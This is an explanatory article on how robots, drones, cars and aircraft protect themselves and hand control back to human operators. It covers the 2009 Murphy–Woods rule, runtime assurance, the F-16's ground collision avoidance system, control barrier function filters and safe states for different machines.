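# How robots protect themselves and hand control back to people

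## The rule that robots should protect themselves and hand over smoothly

Mobile robots, drones, self-driving cars and remotely operated machines work partly on their own and partly under a person's command. Engineers call it a transfer of control, or handover, when command passes from one agent to another, usually from the machine to a person. (Roboticists also use "handover" for passing an object from a gripper to a hand, which is a separate subject.) Many handovers are routine. The difficult ones happen when a sensor fails, a radio link fades or the robot reaches ground that its software cannot deal with. The robot then has to keep itself and its surroundings from harm, and at nearly the same time a person has to receive control and be ready to use it.

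In 2009 Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who studies automation safety at Ohio State University, wrote a single rule requiring robots to protect themselves and to hand control back to people smoothly. They meant it to replace a rule from science fiction that they believed had shaped what society expected of robots.

### Asimov's third law and its replacement

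Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in the 1942 short story "Runaround". The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and the second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, a robot "must protect its own existence", but only "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law". Human safety therefore ranks first, obedience second and the robot's survival last, so a robot ordered to walk off a cliff must do so unless its fall would harm someone.

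Murphy and Woods published their alternative in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, in "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics". Under it, a robot "must be endowed with sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence as ...". The first and second laws here are their own, which differ a good deal from Asimov's.

The rule circulates in two versions, one from the article and one from its press release. The press release, Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), ends the rule with a smooth transfer of control "which does not conflict with the First and Second Laws". It leaves out the article's phrase "other agents", which hints that control might pass to something other than a person. It also returns to Asimov's language of conflict, where the article's wording is about consistency. Robohub, a robotics website, later attributed the press release's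 wording to the article.

Murphy attached little importance to the three-law format. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post for CRASAR, the rescue-robotics centre she directed, she recalled drafting the laws one Saturday morning, out of impatience with colleagues who treated Asimov's as a gold standard. One researcher had told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided heat sources, including people. Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's as a literary device to make a point, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wants laws would do better to start over. The rule is therefore best read as a condensed design requirement, and most of its phrases need explaining.

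### What each part of the rule means

Situated autonomy is the freedom to act alone that suits a robot's present situation. Murphy and Woods had in mind cases where the robot is better informed or more capable than the person, for instance because its sensors are closer to the danger or because the radio link adds a delay. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which Woods co-wrote, divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine much freedom when it has little competence encourages people to trust it too much, while tightly controlling a competent machine wastes its abilities. This happened with the early Mars rovers, which NASA managed through a sizeable team of engineers because a failure would have cost so much. Self-sufficiency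 also depends on the setting. A household thermostat works well unattended indoors, but it was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A manufacturer therefore cannot permanently fix the "sufficient" autonomy in the rule at one level.

In this rule, self-protection mostly means reflexes, such as stopping before a drop or refusing to drive into a wall. More unusually, Murphy and Woods also wanted the whole human–robot system to move smoothly from one division of work to another, whatever "disruption, impasse, or opportunity" prompts the change. Including opportunities means the rule covers a person who takes over early, for a special part of a mission, as well as one who takes over in an emergency. They also wanted designers to identify in advance the kinds of situation that require a transfer, and to write the exchange into the roles of the people and machines involved.

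A transfer is bumpy rather than smooth when it comes late or reaches an unprepared person, and it causes large control errors. Woods and Nadine Sarter analysed such failures in aviation in 1998. A robot can protect itself and still break the 2009 rule, as when a drone swerves away from a mast and then returns the controls to its pilot while banking steeply, with no explanation. Smooth transfer depends heavily on observability, which is how easily a person can tell what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods calls machines that lack it "strong silent automation", a phrase Bradshaw and colleagues quote.

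The rule depends on two companion laws, one of which says that people may not deploy a robot unless the whole "human–robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Murphy and Woods wrote that this includes formal safety plans, checklists for contingencies, and recorders like an aircraft's black box. They also wrote that designers breach their ethical obligations if they disregard what researchers know about bumpy transfers of control. On this view, people are responsible for what the robot does, including how it hands over control.

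Under the companion law on roles, "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." A robot might ignore a hacker, and might ask for a superior's confirmation when someone gives an order beyond their authority. In a handover, control should therefore not simply go to whoever is nearest. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) describes a role by three attributes: competency (the agent can do the action), authority (the agent may do it) and responsibility (the agent answers for the outcome). An agent can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a bystander may be able to push a stalled delivery robot out of the road without having the authority to command it, while the supervisor who has that authority is too far away to see the road.

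Not everyone accepts that the 2009 laws put people in charge. Murphy and Woods objected to Asimov's laws because those laws presuppose a robot that can make moral decisions. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), the announcement of a later article on the subject, says the Murphy-Woods laws make the same assumption. The wording partly supports this criticism, because two of the three laws have "a robot" as their subject, a by-product of the symmetry that Murphy insisted on. But the explanations in the 2009 article require designers to work out how much autonomy suits the situation and to supply the mechanisms for transferring control.

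### Why a robot should not wait for its operator

Murphy and Woods started from the complaint that many commercial robots of the time could not fully protect themselves, although they were expensive and even the cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect stairs. Machines for the military and for bomb squads were the extreme case, because their designers left every safety matter to a remote operator. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. The operator works through a screen, with a time delay, is often tired or overloaded, and may not be fully engaged when something abnormal happens.

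Engineers have known since the 1960s how to build guarded motion, in which a person drives and onboard software blocks dangerous moves. By the late 1980s they had turned it into something like reflexes. Murphy and Woods attribute the slow uptake mainly to money. Such reflexes need additional sensors, which raise the price, and customers tend to be "wildly overconfident" that trouble outside the expected range will be rare. Murphy and Woods base this explanation on their own judgement of the market, not a survey.

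They criticised designers in similar terms for concentrating on what a robot can do alone and underestimating surprise, which leads them to treat the transfer of control as a minor matter. *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004) had already argued that developers underestimate how much coordination with people their machines will need once they enter complex settings. Their criticism also drew on a blunter generalisation that Woods had earlier named "Robin Murphy's law", after his co-author. As reproduced in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law is that any deployment of robots "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and in doing so will create or worsen "a shortfall in mechanisms for coordination with human problem holders", the people who have to answer for the outcome.

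Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) traces this "law" to multiple studies of search-and-rescue operations. Those are demanding settings, with rubble, dust and improvised teams, and a warehouse robot on a flat floor may well reach its target level of autonomy. The law has held up better as a warning about unstructured environments. IJtsma and Hargis, reviewing research on human–robot work some twenty years later, still find that more advanced robots increase the need for cooperation with people. Murphy and Woods called it an irony that a robot with more capability and authority has to take part in more sophisticated coordination. *The autonomy paradox* gives the military example of unmanned aircraft, which fly without a crew but need several shifts of operators, maintainers and analysts on the ground.

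Murphy and Woods referred roboticists to the decades of research on pilots and autopilots for help with transfers of control. Their advice is reasonable, but a pilot sits inside the aircraft and feels it move, whereas a robot's operator may have only one camera view and a delayed signal.

### Resilience, in four senses

"The bottom line is, robots need to be responsive and resilient," Woods told Ohio State University. Resilience is a loose term, and Woods (2015) later sorted its technical uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*. Permacomputing's *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* briefly explains them. Rebound means returning to normal functioning after a disruption. Robustness means being able to resist disruptions that designers already know about. Graceful extensibility means being able to stretch when a surprise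 exceeds what the design allowed for. Sustained adaptability means being able to keep adjusting to repeated changes in conditions over a system's whole life.

The 2009 rule draws mainly on two of these, robustness and graceful extensibility. Self-protection depends on robustness, because designers know about stairs, walls and lost signals and can build a response to each. When the robot meets something for which it has no response, a smooth transfer extends the system's abilities by bringing in a person who may have one. This is graceful extensibility. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of Woods's thinking, describes it as a readiness to recognise that the plan no longer fits and to reconfigure before the gap becomes a failure. That timing largely determines whether a transfer is smooth or bumpy. Rebound matters afterwards, if the robot is to resume its task. Sustained adaptability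 belongs more to the organisation that runs the robot, which can study the robot's recordings and change the design or the training.

Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power poles. Composite poles withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace after a failure. Similarly, a robot whose software refuses more commands resists known hazards better, but a person can do less with it when the situation calls for something the designers ruled out.

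### Robots as products

At about the same time, a British group took Asimov's laws in a different direction. Its members met in 2010 at a retreat organised by two public funding bodies, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and put five principles online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). Bryson, one of the drafters, explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the group intended the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's laws.

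The EPSRC principles replace Asimov's law of self-preservation with "Robots are products", which requires designers to assure robots' safety and security. Owners may want to protect a robot, much as they put alarms in their houses, but human safety always comes before the machine's. The drafting group deleted a phrase that would have secured the right to build "self defence" into a robot. It concluded that a robot should never be "armed" to protect itself, for example with electric shocks against vandals.

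Murphy and Woods disagree with the EPSRC principles less than the slogans suggest. They also held that a robot is legally a product and that its owner or manufacturer is liable, and they wanted robots to protect themselves against falls and collisions. The main difference is that the EPSRC principles cover the robot as someone designs, sells and owns it, down to a possible register of responsible persons, while Murphy and Woods considered the whole "human–robot work system". The EPSRC principles contain nothing about the moment when command passes from machine to person, whereas a work system can at least include a failure at that moment. *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility* (Boddington, 2016) criticised the product idea on related grounds, arguing that safety problems may appear only later, when people use the robot in a particular social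 setting such as a hospital, and may be hard to predict. A failed handover is that kind of problem, because the operator can receive control two seconds too late even if the robot and control console have each passed their tests.

### What the rule leaves open

Read literally, the 2009 rule allows self-protection only where it provides for a transfer of control, and a transfer needs someone to take over. The operator may have lost the link, be busy with another robot, or have gone home. Murphy and Woods partly addressed this problem in their remarks on deployment, where they complained that "return to home if signal lost" and "stop movement if GPS lost" were not yet expected features. Both lead towards a safe state, the condition a machine goes to when it cannot continue its task, such as standing still, hovering or landing. They gave no method for choosing a safe state, and the choice is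 not obvious, because standing still may be fine in a corridor but is dangerous on a level crossing.

More autonomy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) discusses an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, who ran remotely operated robots under four control systems with different amounts of autonomy and measured performance as they varied how much the user neglected the robots. According to the paper, waiting for a person does less harm when that person gives more abstract guidance. The robot can therefore wait longer, but not indefinitely if its battery is failing.

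The other gap is that the rule doesn't settle whether an order or the robot's self-protection takes priority when they conflict. Asimov ranked orders above the robot's survival. Murphy and Woods dropped that ranking, and their examples differ on which comes first. In guarded motion, the software blocks a dangerous move unless the person explicitly orders it, so the order takes priority. In an aircraft with envelope protection, software keeps the machine within set limits of speed, attitude and load. The pilot may be unable to override some commands when conditions require very short reaction times, so protection takes priority. Woods again puts the person first in the press release, where he says a robot should not drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge".

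One principle can reconcile the three cases. The robot's protection holds when a danger leaves no time for a person to react, but otherwise an explicit order from someone with the right role overrides it. Murphy and Woods never stated this principle, and it assumes that the robot's sensor readings about the danger are accurate and that the order really comes from the person it seems to come from.

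### One handover from start to finish

Suppose a tracked robot is searching a damaged building while an operator watches from outside, and the floor ahead has fallen in. The hole is the *disturbance*. *Detection* happens when the robot's range sensor finds no floor where there should be one. *Self-protection* follows immediately, when a protective function stops the tracks short of the edge without waiting for anyone. A protective function is onboard software or hardware that limits, changes or overrides commands to prevent damage or injury.

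The robot then decides whether to call a person. If its software finds a way round the hole, the operator need not act. Otherwise, the robot sends a *takeover request*, a signal asking a person to take control, to someone whose role includes the authority to drive. The *time budget* runs from that signal until the machine can no longer cope, which is a long while for a robot parked on firm concrete and a few seconds for a car at speed. The *takeover time* runs from the same signal until the person's first deliberate control input. The transfer can be smooth only if the takeover time is no longer than the time budget.

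In the *takeover*, the operator has to notice the signal, understand why the robot has stopped, and act. An operator who has been watching rather than driving may not be sure which room the robot is in or which way it faces, and may need a good part of the time budget to find out. Then *command passes*, meaning the robot's software stops issuing its own drive commands and the operator's take effect, so that only one of them is steering. *Human control* begins with the operator's first deliberate input, which may send the robot over the edge if there are survivors below and no other way down.

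## How a robot keeps itself from harm

In the damaged building, a protective function stopped the robot before it reached the hole. Protective functions range from reflexes that connect one sensor to one action to filters that can check any command, whether it comes from a joystick or a neural network. For each function, a designer has to decide what it senses, what triggers it, what it does, and when it stops intervening.

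### Reflexes

A typical cliff sensor on a robot vacuum cleaner shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. The reflection weakens where the floor drops away. When it falls below a set threshold, the robot stops and backs off, then resumes normal driving as soon as the sensor detects the floor again. This needs no map or prediction, so not much can go wrong except the reading itself. For example, black carpet can cause a false alarm because it reflects so little infrared.

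In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks and his team built a fuller set of reflexes into Allen, a wheeled robot that measured distances by sonar. Its software treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects pushing much harder. Allen then moved in the direction of the combined force. Another reflex stopped Allen if it was moving forward and something was directly in its path. With only these reflexes, Allen sat in the middle of a room until something came close, then moved away.

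Brooks's team also gave Allen a layer of software that made it wander and another that sent it towards distant places, while the halting reflex kept running unchanged. As a result, Allen did not always go where the top layer steered it, so that layer had to track the robot's actual movement and correct for the difference. A robot with reflexes may also not go where a human operator steers it, and unless the display shows that a reflex was triggered, the operator may conclude that the joystick is broken.

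### Guarded motion and the cost of delay

Guarded-motion software checks each of the operator's commands against range readings, speed limits and boundaries to decide whether to block it. A block ends when the operator steers somewhere safe or explicitly overrides it.

The software has to act early enough for the robot to stop. The stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The robot covers vτ before the brakes act and v²/2a while braking.

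A robot that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² travels 2 m while braking. An onboard reflex with a delay of 0.1 s adds 0.2 m, for a total of 2.2 m. A remote operator who needs 1.5 s, including signal delay and reaction time, adds 3 m, for a total of 5 m. If the robot's range sensor first detects a hole 3 m ahead, the reflex stops the robot 0.8 m before the edge, while the operator's command takes effect only as the robot reaches the edge at full speed.

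To stop within those 3 m, the operator would have to drive no faster than about 1.4 m/s, whereas the reflex would allow about 2.3 m/s. Better brakes would not remove the 2.8 m difference in stopping distance, because all of it comes from the delay, so the reflex must run on the robot.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Reflexes suit hazards that one sensor can detect and one action can avoid. An aircraft or a walking robot can get into trouble in many more ways, and its main controller may be too complex for engineers to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture addresses this by backing up the complex controller with a simple, verified one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one branch of runtime assurance, the general name for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and change the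 unsafe ones.

A Simplex system has a primary controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, and a backup controller, which is reliable but can do very little. A monitor watches the machine's state and the primary controller's commands, and decision logic chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, since the rest of the system does not depend on how it works, and engineers can replace it without verifying the rest again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

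The monitor has to react before anything visibly goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore count a state as safe only if the machine can avoid harm from then on with its actual brakes and engines.

A robot can check whether a command is safe by simulating whether it could still escape danger afterwards. A monitor predicts where the primary controller's latest command would put the robot one step later, then simulates a backup manoeuvre from that point, such as full braking. The command goes through if the simulated robot stays clear of obstacles and ends in a state it can maintain, such as a standstill for a ground robot or a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Because the system only accepts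 commands that leave an escape open, the robot can still follow the last escape that worked if a later simulation fails to find a new one.

Alternatively, engineers can calculate the set of safe states in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the next state lies inside it. This check needs little onboard computing power, but calculating the set becomes intractable for complicated machines. Simulation works better for such machines and for changing surroundings, though its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run.

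Designers decide separately when the backup controller should return control to the primary one. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, so it may switch rapidly back and forth at the boundary. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out motors and makes the ride unpleasant. A latched system stays with the backup until it meets a release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position, or a decision by a person who has looked at the problem.

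Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with the emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task in a simpler way. A delivery robot with a reversionary controller might drive home slowly without calling anyone.

A machine with several backup manoeuvres needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary while it climbs. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

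### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter is a Simplex system whose primary controller is the pilot. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or loss of consciousness. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

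In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while warnings sounded in the cockpit and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor could not tell from outside whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. He found out after the mission from the recording of the student's head-up display.

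The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. "Do no harm" means that the system must not push the aircraft out of controlled flight or beyond what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. It therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. "Do not interfere" means that pilots must remain free to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and would then lose its protection altogether. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

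The onboard computer finds the last moment to act by predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. Shapiro writes that the system first prompts the pilot to act and begins the automatic recovery only when the path touches the terrain profile.

The designers also had to decide how late an automatic recovery should start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by its "time available", where zero means the aircraft just scrapes the ground. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery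 that starts with less time remaining should not get in the pilot's way.

The system always recovers the aircraft the same way, by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre over calculating an ideal escape for each situation because they could verify it beforehand and pilots recognised it from their own training. The system ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, notifies the pilot, and returns control. Hobbs and colleagues list no requirement that the pilot be conscious before the system returns control. If the aircraft began to dive again, the same test should trigger another recovery.

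Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft. They can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. A pilot who feels disoriented can start the recovery by hand, which transfers control from person to machine. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that an early test team gave pilots a permanent override because they insisted on final authority, and that testing and talks with other test pilots changed that attitude. Hobbs and colleagues still list the pilot's power to interrupt as a requirement.

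Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out how many hours pilots had flown. After adding those figures, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. Flight tests ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it too.

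The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Both counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

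This is strong evidence that a late, brief and predictable intervention can work, but the problem suits the method unusually well because mountains do not move and the aircraft carries a map of them. A robot in a collapsed building has no such map, and a robot on a pavement has to avoid people who may change direction.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot's commands to its own. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the machine safe. The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the machine's state x, meaning its position, speed and so on. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then permits only commands for which

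dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe region h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is never less than h(0)e^(−αt), which cannot be negative if the machine starts in a safe state. If some available command always satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

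Given a requested command u_des, the filter picks the closest permitted command, which is the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while satisfying the condition. If u_des already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so finding u is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve while the machine is moving.

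Suppose the robot from the stopping-distance example is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall at distance D. Its acceleration u can range from −1 m/s² (full braking) to +1 m/s². A natural choice for h is D − v²/2a, the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully now. (Hobbs and colleagues use twice this quantity for a car approaching a wall.) With a = 1 m/s², dh/dt = −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes u ≤ αh/v − 1. If the operator holds the joystick fully forward and α is 1 per second, the filter has the following effect at 2 m/s.

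| Distance to wall | h | Acceleration after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | +1 m/s² (the request passes unchanged) |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 (the robot holds its speed) |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 2 m | 0 m | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter returns control gradually, as its correction shrinks to zero when the operator slows down or steers away. A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With α at 4 per second, it would not change the joystick command until the robot was 3 m from the wall, and at this speed it would have only the last metre to go from full acceleration to full braking.

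Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance D alone would not work, because its rate of change is −v, and no command can change the robot's speed instantly. By the time D approached zero, the robot would be moving too fast to stop.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

These guarantees apply to a mathematical model, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the robot waits until it is 2 m from the wall to brake, because it brakes at 1 m/s² in the model. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Even on a dry floor, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s if the designer left the 0.1 s delay out of the model.

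Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance of limited size to the model and requiring the condition to hold for the worst case within that limit. Here the robot would always assume the floor is wet, so at 2 m/s it would keep 4 m of braking room instead of 2 m. It would be safer but less useful in tight spaces, and it could still fail to stop in time on ice if the designer had only allowed for water.

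Sensing errors do similar damage, because the filter calculates h from measurements. If the range sensor reads half a metre too long, the robot brakes half a metre too late. If the sensor misses a glass door, h stays high and the filter never acts. Designers therefore add checks for missing signals and implausible values. On the F-16, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system does not act when it detects such a fault. The pilot needs to know when this happens, because the system is no longer providing protection.

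### Filters for learned robot policies

Many recent robots run on learned policies, neural networks that turn camera images into movements. Such a network suits the role of primary controller in runtime assurance, because nobody can fully verify it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reviews attempts to add barrier-function filters to vision-language-action models, which generate robot movements from images and written instructions. Hu and colleagues apply collision limits to the model's output while the robot is working. Brunke and colleagues leave the underlying model unchanged and add limits that depend on what objects are, which could stop a robot from carrying a cup of water over a laptop.

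Computing h requires quantities such as distance and speed, but the policy works from pixels. Some hazards are also hard to write down as a formula. In one experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot's learned policy picked up a bag and spilled its contents. A filter that used the same camera images prevented the spill, but it also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to filters that learn only a yes-or-no label for failure. Such a filter has little basis for judging which of two movements is safer until failure is close.

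*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this kind of overcaution. The filter uses only the robot's onboard sensors and works alongside navigation policies that learned by imitating an expert planner or by trial and error. The test uses three simulated scenes (an outdoor area, a lobby and a library) with moving human figures. Each combination of policy, filter and scene gets 100 trials, with the same starting points, goals and human paths every time. The robot succeeds if it comes within 1 m of its goal in 50 seconds without hitting a person or an object. Running out of time counts as a failure, and every failed trial scores zero for clearance, so a filter cannot score well by freezing the robot. The test is limited because its simulated people follow fixed paths, whereas real pedestrians might step aside or stop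 to look.

A robot can avoid every collision and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters protect the vehicle, for instance by keeping it on the road. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

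## What a robot does when it cannot carry on

A protective function can keep a robot out of a hole, but it does not determine what the robot should do next. If the robot has lost a sensor, a motor or its radio link, its software has to choose between carrying on with reduced capability and going to a safe state. Carrying on may get the robot home for repair, or at least to a better place to stop, but it relies on whatever still works. A safe state requires less of the machine, but it leaves the job unfinished and the robot wherever it stopped.

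Designers usually prepare several responses, depending on how much still works. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, defined five "degraded states", described in investigation reports it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). If a fault was harmless, the car finished its shift. If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to base. If a fault threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually while steering it clear of junctions and other high-risk areas. If it lost the main system entirely, it braked quickly and stopped in its lane.

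In this scheme, the better stopping places require more working equipment. A car that drives on with a worsening fault may become unable to reach the roadside and have to stop in traffic. It should therefore choose where to stop while it can still reach more than one place.

### Safe states for different machines

A factory arm bolted to the floor has the simplest safe state. An emergency stop cuts the power, brakes hold the joints, and the arm stays where it is. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call such machines fail-passive, because losing power makes them safe. If a technician takes an hour to arrive, the arm does not become more dangerous in the meantime. The exception is an arm that has pinned someone, because the brakes keep the person trapped.

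A drone that loses its radio link cannot safely cut its power, because it would fall on whatever is below. It can hover, return or land. Hovering gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery. Returning brings the drone back to its pilot, but it requires a satellite position, a clear path at the chosen height and a take-off point that has not moved, which may not be the case if the pilot launched from a boat. Landing on the spot requires the least equipment, but the drone may be over a motorway or a lake.

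Suppose a drone is 1.5 km from home when the link fails. It flies at 10 m/s, needs 30 seconds to land and has four minutes of battery left. The flight home takes 150 seconds, so the drone can hover for at most 60 seconds before it has to leave. With a headwind of 5 m/s, the flight home takes 300 seconds, which is longer than the battery will last. The drone should then look for somewhere nearby to land, and each second of hovering reduces the number of places it can reach. In that wind, a drone following a fixed rule such as "return if the signal is lost" would run out of battery before it got home, even though only the link has failed.

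Large unmanned aircraft share the sky with other traffic, so their safe state should also be predictable. Their operators give air traffic controllers a lost-link route in advance. If the control link fails, the aircraft flies that route and the controllers keep other aircraft away from it.

A spacecraft may have to wait much longer for help. In safe mode, it stops its scientific work, turns any solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits and points an antenna to receive signals from Earth. Power and attitude (the direction the craft points) come first because it cannot receive instructions without them. NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, when its main computer had to compress data and store the flyby commands at the same time. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but engineers had the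 probe working normally again by 7 July.

New Horizons could wait for instructions from Earth on 4 July, but waiting after the same fault on 14 July would have ruined the mission, because the probe could pass Pluto only once. For the flyby, engineers therefore put it in a different mode, in which its software would fix what it could and resume its timetable without waiting for instructions.

For a road vehicle, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the Cruise collision described below in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The paper points out that the industry's standard vocabulary defines the minimal risk condition only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and safety is outside the stated scope of the document that defines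 the term. A car that has stopped on a motorway just beyond a bend can satisfy the definition.

### Legged robots need power to stand still

A two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power mid-step. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which its motors, sensors and balancing software must continuously maintain. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap, because established standards for stopping machinery assume that a machine without power is harmless.

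They built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to find out where the gap lies. The robot picked up and put down one-inch cubes. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety-rated controller sent a stop message over a wireless link. Software on the robot passed the message to the balancing software, which brought the robot to a standing halt. The robot was also meant to stand still if the wireless link failed. In either case, it could not move again until a person reset the system.

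Existing methods can rate this chain up to where the stop message leaves the controller. In a comparable Siemens emergency-stop system, the electronics that evaluate the signal are rated at about five dangerous failures per billion hours. That system ends in two switches that cut the power, which a balancing robot cannot use. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the humanoid's own reaction and claim no certification, partly because the G1's onboard computer is not safety-rated.

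Three of them also worked with Carnegie Mellon researchers on whether a humanoid can stop from its present posture. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the value of a state x as

V(x) is the probability that the robot, starting its stopping routine in state x, reaches a stable standing pose within a time limit without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit.

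A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so Sun and colleagues estimate it in simulation. They take a moment from the robot's normal work, start the stopping routine there and record whether it succeeds. A neural network learns from many such trials to predict the chance of success. Most moments are easy to stop from, and trials from them add little to the network's training, so the method concentrates new trials on states where the network's predictions have been poor.

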